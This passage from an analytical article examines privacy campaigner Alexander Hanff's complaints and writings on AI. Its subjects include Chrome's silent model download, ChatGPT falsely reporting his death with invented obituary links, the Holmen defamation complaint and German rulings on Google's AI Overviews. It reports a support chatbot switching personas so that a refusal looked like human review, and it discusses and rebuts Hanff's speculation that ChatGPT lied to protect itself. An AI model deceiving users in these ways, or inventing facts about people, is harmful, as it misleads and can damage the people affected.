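On 5 May the IDPC sent the whole complaint to Ireland, as is normal under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, because Anthropic's privacy policy names an Irish subsidiary as responsible for European users' data. But the IDPC added that its powers under the ePrivacy Directive were "limited to entities established in Malta". Hanff replied within twenty minutes. He argued that the directive contains no such limit and obliges member states to provide remedies, and that the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy. He wrote that he would complain to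 the European Commission if the IDPC refused to investigate.

The IDPC gave its reasons on 8 May, in an email that Hanff reproduces on That Privacy Guy. It relied on an internal European Data Protection Board document about when an authority can enforce Article 5(3). An authority can act if the company is established in its country, or if the conduct is connected with the activities of a local branch. Otherwise, it can act only if national law supplies another basis, and the IDPC said Maltese law did not. It advised Hanff to take the ePrivacy complaint directly to the Irish authority.

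Hanff says this leaves people in Malta with no remedy against companies based elsewhere. The IDPC will not act, and the one-stop-shop cannot pass an ePrivacy complaint to Ireland. He expects the DPC to refuse as well, because it had turned him down before and because he reads Irish law as having a similar territorial limit. He could sue, but he considers a private lawsuit over a 411-byte file meaningless in practice.

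Part of Hanff's criticism is convincing. By the IDPC's account, a person in Malta whose device a foreign company has altered must rely on a regulator in another country. The IDPC also explained in its reply that the one-stop-shop does not cover the directive, which Hanff had never disputed, but did not answer his argument about effective remedies.

But his conclusion that no remedy exists is premature. Anthropic has an Irish subsidiary, so the DPC should be able to act under the Board's first test, and one old refusal is weak evidence that it won't. Hanff also reads the Board's document as requiring each country to provide another basis for enforcement, but the passage he quotes only describes what happens if a country has done so. His other evidence against Malta is that its regulations refer to "the processing of personal data", although Article 5(3) protects any information. The directive's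 scope clause uses nearly the same words, so Malta may have copied them.

Hanff announced he would ask the Commission to open infringement proceedings against Malta, as it had against the United Kingdom over Phorm. He has not published a filed complaint, and the Commission has not announced a case. He also has not reported whether the DPC accepted the transfer or whether he followed the IDPC's advice to complain directly to the DPC. In late November 2026, the index of That Privacy Guy listed no later post on either matter.

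The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since taken an interest in similar products. In its *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, it said it had been talking to several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of AI models. Its summary doesn't name the companies and refers to the DPC's role under the GDPR, so the talks may be unrelated to Hanff's complaint.

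### Chrome's 4 GB download

On 4 May 2026 Hanff made the same argument about a much larger file, Gemini Nano, a language model of about 4 GB that runs on the user's own computer. Google's Chrome browser was downloading it without asking first.

The test was better controlled than the Claude audit. On 23 April Hanff created a new Chrome profile for an automated survey of 100 websites, with no human keyboard or mouse input. He later found the model in the profile and used macOS's log of file activity, which Chrome cannot edit, to work out how it got there. According to PPC Land (2026), Chrome created the folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April and moved the finished model into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome's own records indicated that it had first checked whether the hardware was powerful enough. Hanff says that Chrome downloads the file again if users delete it.

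Hanff argues that Google needed consent because Chrome works without the model, so the model is not strictly necessary. Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said it used the model for scam detection and tools that developers can build on, without sending data to the cloud. In a statement quoted by Quartz, Google said that in February it had begun rolling out a setting that removes the model, and that "once disabled, the model will no longer download or update".

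This corrects Hanff's claim that ordinary users could opt out only through the tools companies use to manage their computers, since some already had the new setting. It does not answer his legal argument, because Article 5(3) requires consent before the download and an off switch comes afterwards. According to Hanff, the setting did not appear until the download had begun. Google could make a stronger case by arguing that scam detection is a necessary part of a modern browser. The exemption for device security that member states want to add to the cookie rules might help Google, although the model also powers writing aids and other features unrelated to security.

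Hanff also estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from the downloads. He assumed that sending a gigabyte over the internet uses 0.06 kilowatt-hours of electricity, a figure from a 2018 paper, and that each kilowatt-hour causes 0.25 kg of emissions, the EU average. On these assumptions, one 4 GB download uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours and causes 0.06 kg of emissions. The total would be 6,000 tonnes for 100 million devices and 60,000 tonnes for a billion.

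Hanff's arithmetic is right, but his inputs are uncertain. He did not know how many computers had received the model, so his range reflects different guesses. He applied a European emissions figure to downloads worldwide. Network equipment uses much of its power whether or not anyone is downloading, so an average per gigabyte probably overstates the energy one more download adds. Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome 'silently' downloads 4GB AI model to your device without permission* called the assumptions "possibly dubious" but agreed that Google was passing a cost on to others. That cost is easier to measure for someone on a limited mobile connection, since 4 GB can be a whole month's data.

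No regulator appears to have announced a case about the download, and Hanff has not published a formal complaint about it.

### The Maltese police investigation

In the summer of 2026, Hanff wrote on That Privacy Guy that Maltese police had opened a criminal investigation, classified as "Computer Misuse - Unauthorised Access", into his health insurer. He is the only source for this. He did not name the insurer, saying he wanted to protect the investigation and keep attention on the legal point.

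By his account, he visited the insurer's website and did not touch the cookie banner. Advertising and analytics scripts still ran, although the banner's software recorded that he had not consented. The insurer also sent him marketing emails for six months after he told it not to. The emails contained hidden images that tracked when he opened them. On 28 May he sent a legal warning describing this as a crime under Article 337C. The insurer rejected his complaint on 19 June, and he says he recorded the tracking still in operation the next day. He then went to the police's Cyber Crime Unit.

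Hanff argues that loading a script onto someone's computer counts as installing software, and that running it is using the computer without permission. A defence lawyer could reply that anyone who opens a web page asks the browser to fetch and run what the page contains. Hanff's reasoning would also make most commercial websites criminal. He accepts this and says the law has not been enforced.

Hanff meant the warning letter to address intent, the issue that had defeated the complaints about Phorm and Google. He says that a company that carries on after such a warning cannot claim it acted by accident. But the letter proves only that the insurer knew what Hanff thought the law was. If the insurer honestly believed he was wrong, prosecutors could excuse it much as the CPS excused BT.

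Hanff said that the investigation was, to his knowledge, the first of its kind, and that he would write again when it progressed. Opening a file commits the police to very little. By late November, his blog listed no further posts about the case.

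## ChatGPT's false report of Hanff's death and the case for accountability

Hanff's best-known article about AI, *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (The Register, 2023), describes false statements that OpenAI's chatbot made about him when he tested it. He had avoided ChatGPT because he thought it unsafe and did not want to help train it. He first tried it in early 2023, after a colleague asked it about himself and received an answer with invented details.

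### The exchange

Hanff's first prompt was "Please tell me who is Alexander Hanff". ChatGPT returned four paragraphs. The first three gave the wrong place and year of birth (London, 1971) but summarised his career correctly. The fourth stated that he had died in 2019.

Hanff asked how he had died, and ChatGPT answered that public reports did not give a cause. When he asked what the media had reported, it cited well-known news outlets. He then asked for a link to the obituary in the Guardian, which he had written for, and ChatGPT produced links to articles that had never existed. He spent several days searching the web and found nothing to suggest he had died.

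After Hanff posted about this on social media, several other people asked ChatGPT who he was and got very similar answers, so it is unlikely that something in his own conversation caused the error.

### How a language model invents an obituary

OpenAI says a model "learns how words tend to appear in context with other words", in a passage quoted in a legal complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025). To answer a question, the model estimates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It does not look anything up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool, and ChatGPT had none when Hanff tried it.

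Many web pages describe Hanff's work, so the model could produce an accurate summary of it. Short biographies often end with the person's death, which can make a sentence about dying a likely continuation even if no source reports that the person died. This is a plausible explanation for the fourth paragraph, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The later answers are easier to explain. Once the conversation included the claim that Hanff had died, the model used it to predict what came next, and his questions about the cause and the obituary presupposed that the claim was true. Newspaper web addresses usually combine the site's name, a section, a date and a few words from the headline. A model can therefore write a convincing address the same way it writes a sentence, whether or not the page exists.

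Such a false statement, presented as fact, is usually called a hallucination. In *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*, Polanco describes a similar error. ChatGPT said that he had died in 2021 at the age of 38 and that the cause had never been disclosed, when he was alive and 41. In InsideHook's *ChatGPT Has Been Making Up Fake Articles by “The Guardian”*, Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, describes an invented reference so plausible that its supposed author could believe it was real.

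### The case against ChatGPT

Hanff argued that OpenAI had used personal data without following the rules, that ChatGPT had produced a false story with false evidence, and that such stories could cause people to lose jobs or loans. He said ethical frameworks had failed to prevent any of this, and concluded that ChatGPT should be destroyed.

Hanff wrote that ChatGPT should not have had any information about him under "privacy by design", the principle that developers should build data protection into a system from the start. That goes too far, because a legal ground under the GDPR can also cover data from public web pages, and Hanff did not examine which ground OpenAI might rely on. But his suspicion was reasonable, and Italy's data protection authority took enforcement action against OpenAI in early 2023.

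His argument about accuracy was stronger. The GDPR requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay. If that standard applies to a chatbot's answers, a false date of death breaches it, regardless of why the system produced the error.

Hanff illustrated the harm with a job application. A recruiter receives 11,000 applications and asks an AI system to remove candidates who are not real. The system reports that one applicant is dead and cites several obituaries, so the recruiter discards the application. The applicant never learns why and cannot challenge the decision. In a similar example, a bank checks a mortgage applicant, concludes that someone is using a dead person's identity, and triggers a criminal investigation.

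Hanff said these uses already existed or soon would. He had founded a start-up in 2018 that used generative AI to create artificial data, and recruiters, insurers and credit reference companies had told him they wanted to use AI in such ways. Only his own account supports this, and he did not name anyone who had lost a job or loan because of a false answer. The conversations suggest that companies wanted automated screening, but they do not suggest that companies would rely on a chatbot to check whether someone was alive.

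Still, Hanff's point about redress doesn't depend on how common such cases are. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions and lets people ask what data a company holds about them, but a rejected applicant has to suspect a problem before using either right. Hanff returned to automated decisions in 2026, when he criticised the delivery company Bolt on That Privacy Guy. He wrote that its support chatbot had acknowledged a missing food item but twice refused a refund, switching personas so that the refusal looked like a human review.

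Hanff's argument about ethical frameworks is weaker. He relied on a list of seven frameworks under which OpenAI had supposedly trained ChatGPT. The list came from Jon Neiditz, a lawyer interested in AI ethics, and included fairness, privacy by design and "non-maleficence", or minimising harm. Hanff reasoned that either OpenAI had not used the frameworks or they did not work. He cited no OpenAI document showing that it had used them, and such frameworks are mostly guidance for the people who build a system. One bad answer shows that whatever OpenAI did was not enough to prevent it, but not that the principles are worthless.

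### Whether ChatGPT lied

Much of the article is about ChatGPT's possible motives. Hanff asked why it had "decided" to invent the story and described the fake links as "doubling down on the lie". He also wondered what it might do to avoid being exposed as a liar, and whether it might conclude that its critics should be eliminated for the greater good.

Nothing in the exchange supports the claim that ChatGPT lied to protect itself. To lie, a speaker has to believe that a statement is false and want someone else to accept it. ChatGPT could have produced everything Hanff saw by generating likely continuations of the text, and it supplied the links only after he asked for one. Hanff himself called it a "non-intelligent, response-predicting large language model" at the start of the article, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it protects itself.

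Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to Hanff. The closest is John Naughton's Guardian column from the same year, which the AI Incident Database reprints. Naughton was writing about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and criticised people's "incurable desire to interpret machines in anthropocentric ways". The criticism applies to Hanff's passages on lying, but doesn't address his points about accuracy and redress.

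Without a motive, the call to destroy ChatGPT loses most of its support. A better argument would be that OpenAI cannot reliably correct what its model produces about people, and so cannot comply with the law. Regulators can ban a company from processing personal data, which would be the nearest legal equivalent to what Hanff wanted. But they would first have to consider whether a less drastic measure, such as blocking false answers about a particular person, would be enough.

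Hanff sent OpenAI a formal letter asking what data about him the system could use and why it had reported him dead. He had received no answer when the article appeared. The GDPR normally allows a month to answer a request for personal data, and he had first used ChatGPT only about a week before writing the article, so the lack of a reply was not yet a breach. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published an answer since.

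### Whether users corrected the error

Hanff also reported that ChatGPT had stopped telling people he was dead. He believed it stopped because several users had told it he was alive, and he warned that a hostile state could use the same method to spread falsehoods.

This explanation is unlikely. A correction can change later answers in the same conversation, but it does not change the model that other people are using. OpenAI can use conversations to train later versions, but a few corrections would be unlikely to alter everyone's answers within days. Answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and OpenAI may have changed the system or blocked the claim. Hanff did not publish a before-and-after test that could distinguish between these possibilities.

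A later case shows how an update can have this effect. ChatGPT had falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as a murderer, but it stopped doing so after OpenAI added web search, according to Dawn (2025). Hanff's broader worry about manipulation is still reasonable, but a state would be more effective if it planted false material on websites that AI companies use for training or search.

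### The Holmen complaint

Holmen, who is not a public figure, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. He complained to OpenAI and, according to noyb, received a template reply.

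On 20 March 2025, noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. noyb made the same argument about accuracy as Hanff, but did not claim that ChatGPT had any motive. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine. OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate, but noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg said that a "tiny" disclaimer was clearly not enough.

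The evidence in Holmen's case is less complete than in Hanff's. The Decoder reported that noyb had released a screenshot of the accusation but not the whole conversation. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the conversation, which might have influenced the answer. The Decoder could not reproduce the claim with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, although this proves little because OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in the meantime. Noyb said other accounts had produced the same false answer, but it did not publish proof.

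noyb had tried to keep the case out of Ireland. It named OpenAI's American company as the respondent and argued that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and had no real control over the model. The attempt failed, at least in practice. By 30 June 2025 Ireland's DPC had become the lead authority, as noyb records on its case page. The complaint was still pending in late January 2026, and neither authority appears to have published a decision since.

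### The Munich ruling on Google

A German court has moved faster in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted two publishing companies an interim injunction (LG München I, 2026). When users searched for the name of the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam", a term that Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview described the shop as a scam. It also linked the publishers to disreputable companies they had no connection with and accused them of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions.

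German law normally treats a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm its results cause, and requires it to act only once someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The court instead held Google directly responsible, because the overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had combined material from several websites into a new text, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies. Only Google controlled the system, and Google could have compared the summary with its sources.

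Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a publisher is still responsible for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It also said Google's approach would leave a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations, and might have no claim against Google unless the falsehood was obvious.

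Under German law, such an injunction does not require proof of fault, so the publishers did not have to show that anyone at Google meant to defame them. They had also written to warn Google on 2 February, and Google told them to use an online form. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only after such a warning, but did not need to decide this.

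The court's reasoning would help someone in Hanff's position, since ChatGPT's report of his death was also a new statement without a source. But the court relied on German personality rights, which protect both people and companies, rather than the GDPR, which protects only people, so the ruling does not settle the Holmen complaint. When a chatbot answers without web search, its owner also has no source pages to check the answer against, although OpenAI could still have investigated once Hanff told it he was alive.

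Other courts are divided. On 1 June, the Berlin II Regional Court refused to attribute AI summaries to Google, reasoning that users understand they come from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, prefers this approach. The Berlin case concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich decision. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability and cites a Hamburg decision of September 2025 that is closer to Hanff's situation because it applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up.

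Google plans to appeal. *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, in The Decoder, quotes the company as saying the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". No result of an appeal appears to be public. If the ruling stands, Google could remove the overviews in Germany, but Techdirt points out that generated answers are a chatbot's whole service, so some companies might withdraw their chatbots there. Strict liability could therefore have an effect close to what Hanff demanded in 2023, at least in Germany.

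### Hanff's view of AI in 2026

Hanff wrote about the ruling in That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* (2026). He and some news reports dated the ruling 12 June, but The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) had covered it three days earlier.

Hanff had asked Google's Gemini which person posed the greatest threat to world peace. By his account, it discussed Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping directly but hedged about Donald Trump. When he challenged it, it agreed that its safeguards were "structurally protective" of Trump. Hanff acknowledged that this confession proved nothing, because a language model "has no genuine idea why it produces what it produces". He argued that Google was responsible either way, for running a biased information service if the confession was true or for publishing invented accusations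 about itself if it was false.

This argument is better than the 2023 one because it doesn't depend on the model's intent. But it stretches the Munich ruling, which concerned false factual claims about identifiable companies, not a cautious tone or omissions. Later in the article, Hanff also went against his own warning when he called American AI models "propaganda machines" based on "their own disclosures". He sent the transcripts to the European Commission and asked it to investigate under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large search engines to assess risks to public debate. The Commission does not appear to have announced any action.

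Hanff now uses AI every day. On That Privacy Guy, he describes a system of 27 AI agents that mostly runs on his own computers. It uses Qwen, a family of models with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. He makes an exception for Claude, which he uses for code and security reviews but never for client work. Ordinary scripts control the task queue, and a person must approve anything before it goes into use.

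He has also replaced dozens of phone apps with private versions that send no data to advertisers. In another post on That Privacy Guy, he says Claude Code built him a push-up training app in 15 minutes. He presents this as a way for ordinary users to escape companies that ignore privacy law.

These precautions address some of his concerns from 2023. Local models keep his clients' data away from AI companies, and human approval reduces the risk that a false answer leads directly to a harmful decision. But companies train even local models on large amounts of web text, which contains personal data, and the models can still invent facts about people. He does not explain in either post why his original objections to ChatGPT would not also apply to Qwen and Claude.

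Hanff does not appear to have withdrawn his call for ChatGPT's destruction, and his use of other models does not strictly contradict it. But his demands have changed. He asked Anthropic to fix its installer, not to shut down Claude, and he objected to Chrome's AI model because Google had installed it without consent. He has made a similar argument about Apple, writing that it should be liable for apps if its systems prevent anyone from checking what the apps do with people's data.
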